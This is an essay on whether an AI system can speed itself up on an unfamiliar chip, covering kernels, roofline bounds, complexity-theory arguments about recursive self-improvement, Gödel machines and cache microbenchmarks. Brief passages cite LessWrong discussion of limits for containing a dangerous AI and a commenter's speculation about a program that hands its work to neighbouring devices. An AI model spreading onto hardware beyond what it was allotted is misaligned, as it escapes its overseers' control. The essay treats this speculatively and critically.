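# Can an AI optimise itself for hardware it does not know?

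## What it means to optimise for a processor

Program optimisation means changing a program so that it runs faster or uses fewer resources, without changing its results. Much of this work depends on the processor. The same instructions in the same order can keep one chip busy and leave another idle most of the time, so programmers who need speed rewrite the parts of their software that do the most computation for each new kind of chip.

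A large language model is a program that needs a great deal of computation. If it moves to a processor it has not run on before, its code may still run, but at perhaps a tenth of the speed the chip allows. Could the system close that gap by itself? One answer is that the hardware it can reach and its existing knowledge of its surroundings limit how far it can improve itself. The other is that a capable system can learn how a processor works much as an engineer does, from the manual or by experiment. Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "optimise" and "know".

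### Why one chip runs a program well and another does not

A language model spends nearly all its running time on a few operations over large tables of numbers, mainly matrix multiplication. A *kernel* is a small program that does one such operation on a particular chip. The chip is usually an *accelerator*, a processor designed for this kind of arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system's speed and cost often depend more on the quality of its kernels than on the chip's rated peak performance. It adds that kernels fit one architecture so closely that they transfer poorly to another maker's hardware, or even to the same maker's next generation.

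Optimisations carry over badly from one chip to another because two chips can accept the same commands but carry them out differently. The *instruction set* is the list of commands a processor accepts, such as adding two numbers or loading a block from memory. Documentation normally lists these commands, and a program that uses only them will give the right answers. The *microarchitecture* is how a particular chip carries out the commands, including how many arithmetic units it has, how long each command takes and how its caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) behave. Manufacturers leave much of this unpublished.

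Two chips can share an instruction set and still differ greatly in their underlying hardware. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) compared an Intel Xeon machine with an AMD Opteron machine. Both ran x86 instructions, and their peak arithmetic speeds were almost equal, at 75 and 74 billion operations a second. Each machine ran its own tuned version of a stencil, a computation that updates every point of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours. The Opteron reached 8.0 billion operations a second and the Xeon 2.5 billion. The Xeon was slower because the messages that keep its processors' caches consistent shared a bus with the data moving to and from memory, and could take up half of the bus's capacity.

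Memory causes much of the difficulty on accelerators too. Main memory is large but slow relative to the arithmetic, so designers put small, fast stores beside the arithmetic units. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) lists 192 GB of main memory for NVIDIA's B200 accelerator, while each core's fast scratchpad holds at most 228 KB, according to MLC's *GPU Execution Model*. A kernel that multiplies two big matrices therefore cuts them into tiles that fit the scratchpad and works through them one by one, fetching some of the numbers many times. Bigger tiles need fewer repeat fetches. Doubling the side of a square tile doubles the arithmetic done for each byte fetched, by the formula in *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book written at Google DeepMind. The programmer therefore wants the biggest tile that fits, and that size varies from chip to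 chip.

A program also has to keep all of a processor's cores working at once, and the right way to divide a job among them depends on how many there are. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a collection of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to a block of fast memory. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports 152 available cores on NVIDIA's GB200 and 148 on the newer B300. A program that splits its work into 152 equal jobs, one per core, would take twice as long with four fewer cores, because the last four jobs would need a second pass, during which nearly every core would sit idle. Recompiling the program for the right number of cores removes this waste.

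New instructions matter as well. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each word of a text to the others, and FlashAttention-2 is a well-known kernel for it. On NVIDIA's A100 it reached up to 73 per cent of the theoretical maximum, by the measurements in *FlashAttention-2* (2023). On the next generation, the H100, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, put it at only 35 per cent. Slides from Colfax Research (2024) link the shortfall to two H100 features that the old kernel did not use, a faster matrix instruction and a faster way of loading data into the scratchpad. A new kernel by Shah and colleagues that does use them got up to 85 per cent. (These are shares of the peak. In absolute terms the old kernel did speed up on the H100, from about 230 to about 350 trillion operations a second, while leaving more of the chip unused.)

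Plain code can run much slower than a kernel that is one generation out of date, even when its answers are correct. Williams and colleagues studied an older Opteron machine with a peak of 17.6 billion operations a second. They calculated that a program can reach at most 2.2 billion, an eighth of the peak, if it neither mixes additions evenly with multiplications, nor overlaps independent instructions, nor handles two numbers with one instruction.

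### The roofline bound

An eighth of what, though? *Peak performance* here means the fastest that a given computation can run on a given chip. Nobody can find it simply by trying programs, since a faster one might always exist, so engineers estimate it from two rates, the chip's arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

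The chip cannot finish until it has done the arithmetic and the data has arrived. The formula takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a well-written kernel fetches the next batch of data while it works on the current one. Without this overlap, the time would be the sum, which is at most twice the bound. Engineers call this bound the roofline, after the shape of its graph. As a computation does more arithmetic per byte, its maximum speed rises along a slope set by the bandwidth, then levels off at the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

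Suppose a model has 12 billion weights (the numbers fixed in training), each taking up one byte. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. It runs on a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second and moves 4 trillion bytes a second (4 TB/s) from main memory.

- Moving the weights: 12 billion bytes ÷ 4 trillion bytes a second = 3 ms.
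- Doing the arithmetic: 24 billion operations ÷ 1,000 trillion a second = 0.024 ms.

So a token takes at least 3 ms, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99 per cent of that time. A chip with twice the arithmetic rate would be no faster at this job. The model also cannot stay in the fast scratchpads between tokens. If the chip had 150 cores with 228 KB of scratchpad each, they would hold about 34 MB in total, but the weights take up 12,000 MB.

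When the chip processes many tokens at once, for instance for different users, it reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all of them. At 125 tokens the arithmetic takes 3 ms, as long as reading the weights, and beyond that the arithmetic sets the limit. This leaves out other memory traffic, such as the stored text of each conversation. For a real H100 and two-byte weights, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the crossing point at about 300 tokens.

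The bound shows roughly how much faster a model could run. If the invented model takes 30 ms a token, better kernels could make it up to ten times faster, but at 3.3 ms there is hardly anything left to gain. A speed-up alone does not show how much improvement remains. When Lin and colleagues ran an AI agent on the 235 kernel problems of their NVIDIA benchmark, they found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over the ordinary PyTorch version and how close it came to the hardware bound. A kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still be more than ten times slower than the bound.

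The estimate can err in either direction, though real chips seldom reach it. *FlashFormer* (2025), a real counterpart of the example, is a kernel that runs a whole language model one token at a time on an H100. It uses roughly 82 per cent of the rated bandwidth. A program that only copies data gets 90 per cent, so the practical limit is probably near that. Lin and colleagues point out that heat and power limits can slow a chip further.

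The two rates also leave out possible bottlenecks. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) found that on NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips, once the matrix multiplications in attention run efficiently, the steps around them can limit the speed. The B300 has 1.5 times the GB200's arithmetic rate in a low-precision format, but it was slightly slower in one long-text test in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, at 2,945 trillion operations a second against 2,998 trillion.

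The peak depends on the computation as well as the chip, so a program can also beat the bound for one computation by doing a different one. The AI system in *Xe-Forge* (2026), which optimises kernels for an Intel GPU, got some of them above the roofline by restructuring the algorithm to need fewer operations. Storing the invented model's weights in half a byte each would likewise cut its time from 3 ms to 1.5 ms, but it would then be a slightly different model, with slightly different outputs.

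### Two things called self-optimisation

An AI system that "optimises itself" might be running the same computation faster or becoming more capable. If the invented model's kernels improve until it takes 3 ms a token instead of 12, it produces four times as many tokens an hour, but they are the same tokens it would have produced anyway, apart from differences caused by rounding. The model becomes more capable if someone, perhaps the system itself, changes its weights, training or way of working so that it solves problems it used to get wrong. Arguments about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself or its successor better, including better at making further improvements, are mostly about capability.

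The two kinds of improvement are connected. Four times as many tokens an hour can allow longer reasoning, more attempts at a problem or more experiments on the next model, and some of that may make the system more capable, though the gain has to be measured and need not be close to fourfold. Their limits are not equally predictable. Anyone with the two rates can calculate beforehand that no kernel will take the invented model below 3 ms on the invented chip, but no comparable formula gives the most capable model that a chip could run. A system that has reached the peak on its hardware may therefore still have plenty of room to become more capable, and a system stuck at a tenth of the peak might still improve its training methods.

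### Where knowledge of a chip comes from

To get near the bound, a system needs facts about the chip. Some may be *built in*, meaning that they were in its code or trained weights before it started work on the chip. It may *read* others in a manual, a data sheet or sample code. It may also *measure* them by timing programs on the chip, often with microbenchmarks, which are tiny programs that each test one property of the chip.

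Measuring a machine can give different answers from reading its documentation. Williams and colleagues thought that an optimisation manual could supply most of what they needed to know about a machine's arithmetic, but that they needed experiments to understand its memory. For example, the Xeon and the Opteron were both specified to read a little over 21 GB a second from main memory, but in a standard bandwidth test the Opteron reached 16.6 GB a second and the Xeon 5.9. Someone with only the data sheets would have expected the two machines to run the stencil about equally fast.

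Systems that write kernels today tend to draw on all three. The agent in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) starts from a language model, consults a library of hardware facts, expert advice and example kernels, and then profiles its code to find the slow parts. Yu and colleagues explain that such libraries are needed because language models may forget or make up the details of a particular instruction set, even though they pick up a lot of hardware expertise from the code and documentation in their training data.

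Knowledge of processors can be *general* or *specific*. General knowledge is about processors as a class: that fetching from main memory is slow, that caches speed up programs that reuse nearby data, that idle cores are wasted capacity. Specific knowledge is about one chip, such as the B300's 148 cores. Most specific knowledge does not carry over to a new chip, but general knowledge does, and it helps a great deal in learning the new chip's specifics. For example, a programmer who knows that scratchpads exist knows to look up their size, or to find it by timing larger and larger tiles until the speed drops.

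Language models already know a lot about processors in general. *QuArch* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 2,671 expert-checked questions about computer architecture. Every model scored between 84 and 91 per cent on recall, but scores ranged from 34 to 73 per cent on questions that required analysis, design or implementation, so models that knew the facts could not always use them. For example, when a question didn't say whether each memory address referred to a word or a byte, models sometimes assumed a word, although almost every real machine uses bytes. They could answer correctly once the question specified which. All ten models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the gap between recall and the harder questions may well have narrowed since.

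Working on unfamiliar hardware is therefore different from having no knowledge of processor design. A language model optimising for a chip announced last week may not know its core count, its best tile size or the quirks of its new instructions, but it knows what a cache is and why tiling helps. A system that had never read anything about computers would have to discover from timings alone that caches exist. The pessimistic answer is much more plausible for such a system, but no present-day language model starts with so little knowledge.

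## The case that hardware and prior knowledge set the limit

The pessimistic answer rests on two limits. One is that software cannot do more than its hardware can compute. The other is that a system cut off from new information cannot learn anything about the world, including a processor it has never run on, beyond what its code already contains. Most people who defend these limits were arguing about recursive self-improvement in general, so readers have to work out what their arguments imply for a system on an unfamiliar chip.

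### What the hardware can compute

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts hardware first in a list of obstacles to self-improvement. He points out that every program needs hardware for memory, communication and processing, and that physics limits what any hardware can do. The limits come from such things as the speed of light and quantum noise, and no future kind of computer will remove them. Yampolskiy accepts that today's machines are nowhere near them. These limits surely exist, but they are much too loose to matter to a system that has just moved from one chip to another.

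The bound is far tighter once the hardware is fixed. The invented language model of the previous section needs at least 3 ms per token on its chip, however good its kernels are. A program may also run out of ways to speed itself up well before it reaches the physical limit. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. In the paper's illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The gains would run out because each pass makes the supercompiler faster without giving it any new optimisations to apply.

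Human programmers may already have found most of the available speedups. The LessWrong post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* claims that programmers such as John Carmack, known for fast game engines, quickly reached the best that software could do on each new generation of hardware. If that is generally true, an AI system that takes over the job will find little to improve, and its speed will depend on the chips it can get. The history of attention kernels only partly fits the claim. People brought attention much closer to the H100's peak performance, but only by writing a new kernel, and most code never gets that much care.

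Yampolskiy also argues for the importance of hardware from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some kinds of problem, the work probably grows so steeply that nobody will ever solve large cases exactly. Yampolskiy argues that better solutions to these problems will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that arguments of this type leave out constant factors, extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Constant factors matter most here, because a better kernel speeds up a program by a constant factor. A tenfold speedup cuts a ten-day run to one day, even though the program stays in the same complexity class.

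A system can also escape a particular chip's bound by moving to a better chip, or by helping to design one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate sources of progress, and expects all of them to level off eventually. Until they do, the ceiling can rise. (How badly a shortage of computing power would slow this down is a separate dispute.)

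The first bound is firm, and easy to calculate for a given computation on a given chip, but it does not depend on what the system knows. It explains why the invented model can never produce a token in 1 ms, but not why the model should be stuck at 30 ms when 3 ms is possible. The pessimist needs the second bound to explain that.

### Mahoney's sealed programs

In June 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer, asked SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) required that the agents improve without an outside test to pick the better versions and without anyone telling them how. One argument against the possibility was that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity."

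The *algorithmic complexity* of a piece of data, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is normally no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. A program that receives no input therefore cannot print a long record of coin tosses unless it already contains the record in some form. The same applies to facts about a chip, to the extent that nobody could deduce them from general principles.

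That September Mahoney announced a draft paper with a formal definition. Yampolskiy sets it out roughly as follows:

- A goal is a function G that gives every possible output a score.
- P(t) is the output of program P when it receives the number t as its input and has t steps in which to run. If it has not finished by then, the output counts as 0.
- P has the goal G at time t if some longer running time would give a higher score and no longer running time would give a lower one.
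- Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q scores higher in the same time (the full definition adds a condition on how the two compare later on).
- P₁ is recursively self-improving if it starts an endless sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program improves on the one before, and each prints the next when it receives the special input −1.

Mahoney's result is that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program is at most O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can reproduce the nth program by running the first to get the second, running the second to get the third, and so on. Writing K for complexity and c for a small constant:

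K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

The complexity of the first program does not depend on the generation number n, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. The programs can therefore have gained about 10 bits after a thousand generations, 20 after a million and 30 after a billion. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The extra bits only record how many generations have passed. NVIDIA's B300 has 148 cores, a number that fits into 8 bits. A sealed sequence of programs might well produce the number 148 at some point, but nothing in the sequence depends on the B300, so no program in it would have any basis for choosing 148 over 152 as the number of cores.

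The model does not include an unfamiliar chip, though. All the programs run on one abstract machine, fixed from the start, on which every step takes the same time. To apply the result to a system that has moved to new hardware, one has to treat the chip as a fact about the outside world and assume that the system receives no information about it. The conclusion depends mainly on that assumption, which Mahoney adopted by definition. In a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney wrote that self-improvement "does not make use of external information not available at the start". On these grounds Mahoney did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement, but did count books on how to write books. An AI system that read a chip's manual would likewise not be improving itself in Mahoney's sense, even if it ended up running ten times faster.

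Denis, another subscriber, objected that there is no real difference between a program and the data it works on, so a program that "rewrites itself" is just a program running. Mahoney conceded that, by the paper's definitions, a self-improving program is no different from an ordinary program that does better with more time. The theorem therefore applies to sealed programs in general, whether or not they rewrite their own code.

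Mahoney's June list also included the claim that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent reliably would already have to be that intelligent. A few days later, Mahoney considered tests that are hard to pass but easy to check, such as factoring large numbers or winning at chess, and found problems with them too. For example, two agents might eventually solve chess completely, after which the test would show no further improvement, and choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. Even if these objections hold for intelligence, speed is easier to test. A system can compare two kernels by timing them and checking that their answers agree, without being intelligent enough to have written the faster one.

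### Complexity and ability

The claim that a machine cannot output a more complex machine is false as Mahoney stated it. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample that Peter de Blanc posted on the list. In it, a machine with a model number makes copies of itself, and each copy's number is one higher than its parent's. The machine and its descendants are infinitely many different machines. But if the first machine has complexity K, only finitely many machines can have a complexity of K or less, because there are only finitely many programs that short. Some descendant must therefore have a complexity above K. The parent of the earliest such descendant has a complexity of K or less, so it has produced a machine more complex than itself.

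The counterexample is sound, but it gives optimists little support. A model number takes about log n bits to write, which is just the amount allowed by Mahoney's bound, announced three months later. McCabe called the counterexample correct but beside the point, and supplied the theorem that does hold: the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. McCabe thought the theorem mattered little to AI, for two reasons. A billion PCs are perhaps not much more complex than one, but they can do far more. And any device in the real world receives inputs of enormous complexity, so the limit on programs that receive no outside input does not apply to it.

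Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the first of these reasons in the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity (strictly, de Blanc's machine shows that it can gain a few bits), but denies that this keeps it from becoming more capable. Suppose a 400-bit program simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves, develops science and builds a civilisation that spans galaxies. By the mathematical definition, the whole civilisation has a complexity of 400 bits. One human brain has much more, because picking out that particular brain from all the possible ones takes a lot of information. Yet the civilisation would be vastly more capable than the brain, while random noise, which has the highest complexity of all, has no abilities.

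Defenders of the complexity argument have a more technical reason for linking complexity with ability. No program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. At best, a solver can do this for programs up to about its own complexity, so a more complex solver might seem able to handle more cases. Yudkowsky answers that this is only an upper bound, and that nearly all solvers fall so far short of it that raising it would not make them any better.

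One of Yudkowsky's remarks bears directly on unfamiliar hardware. Looking at the stars, the essay argues, is little use for learning mathematics that one could not have worked out with one's eyes shut, but it is a good way to find out where in the universe one is. Most of what a system needs to know about a new chip is of this second kind. Given unlimited time and memory, a sealed system could imagine every possible processor and work out the best kernel for each. It would still not know which of these processors it was running on. (It would not have unlimited time and memory either, and Yudkowsky allows that a mind running on a laptop might be more limited in practice.)

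The dispute returned in 2023, when a Twitter user called Anton argued that Kolmogorov complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post, quotes the argument and answers it. Anton defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argued that a more intelligent program must be more complex because it predicts more of the world's complexity. Anton concluded that a program cannot improve itself, because it cannot produce a successor more complex than itself.

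The post rejects the second step. A short program could specify an ideal reasoner, which updates its beliefs perfectly on whatever it observes. A bad reasoner can be very complex, since describing it means describing all its mistakes. A successor may well be no more complex than its predecessor and still predict better. One commenter gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred points of the ball's path and draws straight lines between them is more complex than one that uses the equation of a parabola, and less accurate. Another reader defended Anton by suggesting that the argument was about the shortest program for a given level of prediction. The reply was that an AI written by people is unlikely to be the shortest such program, so it would have plenty of room to improve.

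Kolmogorov complexity also leaves out running time, as the post and several commenters pointed out. The post's version of the argument treats complexity as a property of the function, so a slow kernel and a fast one that compute the same function have the same complexity. The improvement is entirely in running time, so the argument does not limit it. One commenter listed rewriting an AI's low-level code to run faster as an obvious case of self-improvement that the argument fails to exclude.

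The same commenter agreed with Anton that some facts about the world are unpredictable and that a system has to observe them. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, a person who has not seen the coin cannot find out how it landed by building a more intelligent successor. The commenter added that people who expect recursive self-improvement do not make the mistake of thinking otherwise. They expect an AI to draw more conclusions from what it knows, take in more of the available data and carry out more plans.

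A chip's core count is somewhat like the hidden coin, though a system that knows something about processors can do better than guess. If it has narrowed the possibilities to a thousand equally likely designs, it lacks only about 10 bits of information. The complexity argument shows that it cannot get those bits by thinking, however long it takes, but a single line of a data sheet might contain them.

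### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

The arguments so far are about what no sealed program can do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that does improve itself, and it shows in detail where the program uses knowledge of its hardware. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) gives the fullest account.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at it. The other searches for mathematical proofs. The proof searcher has a set of axioms, statements that it takes as true, and these cover everything that a proof about the machine might need:

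- what each hardware instruction does to the contents of the machine's memory and registers;
- how much each instruction costs, for instance in time;
- what the machine's initial state is, including all of its initial software;
- what is known about the environment, in the form of probabilities where necessary;
- what the machine is trying to achieve, as a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

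Schmidhuber's example of the first kind is an axiom for a 64-bit machine. Under this axiom, the register that holds the address of the next instruction goes up by one at every step, unless it has reached its maximum value or the program has called for a jump.

The searcher then works through programs that generate proofs, giving more time to the shorter ones. Each may propose a piece of new code, and the searcher looks for a proof of one particular theorem about it:

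expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of carrying on with the search

When the machine finds such a proof in time to act on it, it runs the new code, which can replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such rewrite is the best available in a certain sense, because the proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing the search, even counting the chance of finding something better later.

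A Gödel machine's initial proof search can be extremely slow. If there are 100 possible instructions, a proof-generating program ten instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the search time, so finding the proof may take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines as variants of a brute-force approach that is not feasible in practice. The design is still useful for this question because it puts everything the machine knows about its hardware in one place.

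Schmidhuber writes in *Gödel Machines*, another paper on the design, that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, for instance because its axioms are too weak. It is a fairly safe inference that the machine could therefore miss speedups on an unfamiliar chip if it lacked axioms about the hardware. Suppose it knows what each instruction does but not how long it takes. It could prove that two kernels always give the same answers but not that one was faster, so it would keep the one it had, even if that kernel ran at a tenth of the chip's peak. Without axioms about what the instructions do, it could not even prove that the answers were the same.

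Wrong axioms would be more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose the machine runs on a B300, with 148 cores, but its axioms describe a GB200, with 152. It currently splits each job into 148 equal parts. It can prove from its axioms that 152 parts would take nearly 3 per cent less time, so it makes the change. The job then needs a second pass and takes almost twice as long, even though the proof contained no mistake. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that a rewrite is the best one according to the axioms, which is useful only if the axioms are true of the chip.

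The machine might not discover the error, either. It can replace its axioms only if it can prove from the old ones that doing so is useful. It can also observe itself, using an instruction that turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem with the time attached. An observation might contradict what the axioms predict. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove that any rewrite was useful.

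Schmidhuber provides a way around much of this. Real hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine would treat statements about its hardware as probable rather than certain, and a failed prediction would not have to produce a contradiction. The machine can also run experiments when it can prove that they are worth the resources they use. It seems to follow that a Gödel machine could start on a new chip with a range of possible core counts and instruction times and narrow them down by measurement. It would need to know in advance what sort of thing a processor is, but not the specifications of the new chip.

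Steve Omohundro, another early writer on self-improving AI, set a similar limit. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described a system that would write provably correct and fast code for any well-defined problem. He first said that someone would have to give it the hardware architecture, along with the problem and the kinds of cases to expect. Later in the talk, he said the system probably has to know only what the machine's instructions mean, and can learn about the microarchitecture by using machine learning to estimate how well the instructions perform, including how well the cache works.

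### Software and the machine that interprets it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, makes a more philosophical case for the importance of hardware. What software does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so Bennett argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed and that claims about how a purely software superintelligence would behave lack a sound basis. Bennett calls the mistake *computational dualism*, by analogy with the doctrine that mind and body are separate substances. Bennett instead describes an intelligent system as part of its environment, with no separate program that acts on the world through an interpreter, and derives upper bounds on intelligent behaviour from that description.

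How much of this carries over to kernels depends on what "behaviour" means. Engineers work hard to make a program give the same answers on every chip that accepts its instructions, so if behaviour means answers, hardware matters much less in practice than Bennett's argument suggests. If it means answers within a given time, Bennett is right, because a program's speed is defined only for a particular machine. But that is a reason for a system to find out about its hardware, and nothing in Bennett's premise suggests that it cannot.

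A LessWrong contributor considering how to contain a dangerous AI named four things that could limit it: the hardware it thinks with, the data it can learn from, the hardware through which it can affect the world, and the process by which it chooses what to aim for and what to explore. Under data, the contributor recalled a speculation that a computer with no senses could work out the laws of physics, and what it is made of, by measuring its hardware's limitations against its internal clock. The contributor thought this was possible in theory, but that limited hardware and a limited search process would probably make it too difficult in practice, or the results too unimportant to matter.

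That doubt is reasonable, although the contributor offered no calculation to support it. However, it concerns a much harder task than optimisation. A system would have to derive a theory of matter from a few timings to infer the laws of physics from a clock. It can choose a tile size just by noticing at what size the program slows down, without knowing what the chip is made of. The contributor also did not expect a shortage of data to hold an AI back for long, because nobody can stop other people from supplying it.

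### What the system has to be given

McCabe's theorem is the clearest statement of the second bound. A program's output cannot contain more information than the program and its input together, apart from a small constant. So if a system produces a kernel that fits the B300, and not by luck, the relevant facts about the B300 were in the program or the input. The input can include facts that the system has read or measured, so the theorem does not show that the facts have to be built in.

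The argument does have force when a system is sealed off. If a system has to write a kernel for a chip it cannot run code on, with no documentation and nobody to ask, it can only guess at whatever it does not already know about the chip. A system that runs on the chip but has no clock is not much better off. Yampolskiy left open whether recursive self-improvement can happen in an isolated system or needs contact with the outside. To optimise itself for an unfamiliar chip, a system does seem to need some contact with the chip or with a description of it.

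Even a system with every manual and a good clock needs some prior knowledge. Yudkowsky writes in *Complexity and Intelligence*, "Before you can learn, you must have the prior that structures learning." A system can learn nothing from timings unless it has some idea of what might cause them, or at least a general habit of looking for patterns. So the pessimist can claim only that general knowledge is needed, and language models already have a great deal of it.

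## The case that a capable system can learn the hardware

Under McCabe's theorem, a system can take in as many facts about a chip as it can read or measure. The optimistic view is that it needs fairly few and can get them quickly. People designed the chip largely out of repeated parts and usually wrote a manual for it. If the manual leaves something out, the system can find it with a microbenchmark.

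*PALMED* (Derumigny, Bastian and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how few facts there are to learn about the hardware. It describes a tool that works out how much each instruction uses each shared resource in a processor core. For one Intel chip, the resulting table covers 2,586 instructions and 17 shared resources, so it has fewer than 44,000 entries. The invented language model from the earlier sections has about 270,000 weights for every entry.

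Processors are also regular. Ritter and Hack (2020), in *PMEvo*, tested several hundred instructions on each of three processors and could drop 53 to 69 per cent of them from the analysis, because each behaved the same as some other instruction in every test. Much also carries over between generations. Abel and Reineke (2018), in *uops.info*, write that the high-level structure of modern processors is well known and stable, while the lower-level details change. A system with information about older chips therefore has a rough guide to what to look for in a new one.

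One LessWrong commenter imagined a self-optimising program that would recompile itself to run faster, split its work into parallel parts, and then find instructions that the manufacturer had never documented. After that it would exploit quantum effects in the processor or memory and hand work to neighbouring devices. Another commenter objected that many problems have known limits on how fast anyone can solve them, and the first replied that such limits hold only for given hardware. Recompiling and parallelising are ordinary engineering, and people regularly find undocumented features of chips, but the first commenter offered no mechanism for the quantum effects.

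### How much data a strong reasoner needs

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that a good enough reasoner can learn a lot from very little data. He imagines an Earth with an average IQ of 140, where people see stars brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit a second for six or seven weeks, or about 4.2 million bits in total. They work out that the bits form a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. More pictures arrive every ten years, and after the third, people can predict the next ones well.

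Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that data limits what anyone can infer, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he argues that people fall far short of this limit.

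A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the passage about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading, if the superintelligence has nothing but the three frames to go on. There is a good reason for doubt. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same three frames, to far greater precision than a webcam can record, so the frames give no grounds for preferring Einstein's. (Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would think of the theory.)

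Chips are much easier in this respect because different designs produce visibly different timings. A program that keeps reusing 48 KB of data slows down if the cache holds 32 KB, but not if it holds 64 KB. Unlike the superintelligence with the webcam, a system on a new chip has also read about thousands of older ones. The case for learning the hardware therefore doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claim about the apple.

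Even a perfect reasoner would have to wait for its experiments, though. Thinking alone can't show how a new drug affects people over ten years, and this is a serious objection to many forecasts of what a superintelligence could quickly do. The objection is much weaker for a system that studies the processor it runs on, because many of its experiments are very short. The people in Yudkowsky's story have so little data that they spend ten years thinking about each picture, but a system on a new chip can often measure something in less time than it would need to work out the answer by reasoning. If a read from main memory takes 80 nanoseconds, the invented model, at its slow speed of 30 ms a token, could make 375,000 reads in a row in the time it takes to produce one token.

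### Reading the caches from a list of timings

The standard way to learn a processor's memory system is *pointer chasing*. A program fills an array with memory addresses, each pointing to another place in the array, so that they form a closed ring. It then follows the ring, reading each address to find the next. A processor can normally overlap several reads, which would hide how long each one takes. Here it can't start a read until the previous one has supplied the address. Dividing the total time by the number of reads therefore gives the delay of a single read.

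The program repeats the walk with larger and larger arrays. On an invented chip, it might get these timings (also invented):

| Size of array | Time per read |
|---|---|
| 16 KB | 1 ns |
| 32 KB | 1 ns |
| 64 KB | 4 ns |
| 256 KB | 4 ns |
| 1 MB | 4 ns |
| 2 MB | 80 ns |
| 16 MB | 80 ns |

The time jumps twice, so the chip probably has two levels of cache. The smaller one takes 1 ns to read and holds at least 32 KB but less than 64 KB. The larger one takes 4 ns and holds between 1 and 2 MB. Main memory takes 80 ns. To find the smaller cache's exact size, the program can try 48 KB, then 40 or 56 KB, halving the gap each time. With a million reads per row, measuring the whole table takes less than a fifth of a second. Real timings are messier because caches differ in which data they discard, and processors try to predict the next address and fetch it early. A ring in scrambled order makes the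 next address harder to predict.

Varying the spacing between the addresses also reveals the length of a cache line, the fixed block in which a processor fetches memory. Suppose the lines are 64 bytes long and the array is 16 MB. If successive addresses are 16 bytes apart, only one read in four has to go to main memory and the next three use the line it just fetched, so the average read takes about 21 ns. At a spacing of 32 bytes the average is about 40 ns, and from 64 bytes upwards it stays at 80 ns. The time stops rising once the spacing reaches the length of a line.

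The best-known version of the test is part of *lmbench*, a set of small benchmarks that McVoy and Staelin published in the 1990s. According to the manual page distributed by Ubuntu, the test varies both the array size and the spacing to measure the size and delay of the caches and the delay of main memory.

A programmer needs these numbers to choose tile sizes. To multiply matrices from the small cache, the program must fit three square tiles, two for the inputs and one for the result, into the 32 KB that the cache certainly has. At four bytes per number, each tile can be at most 52 numbers on a side.

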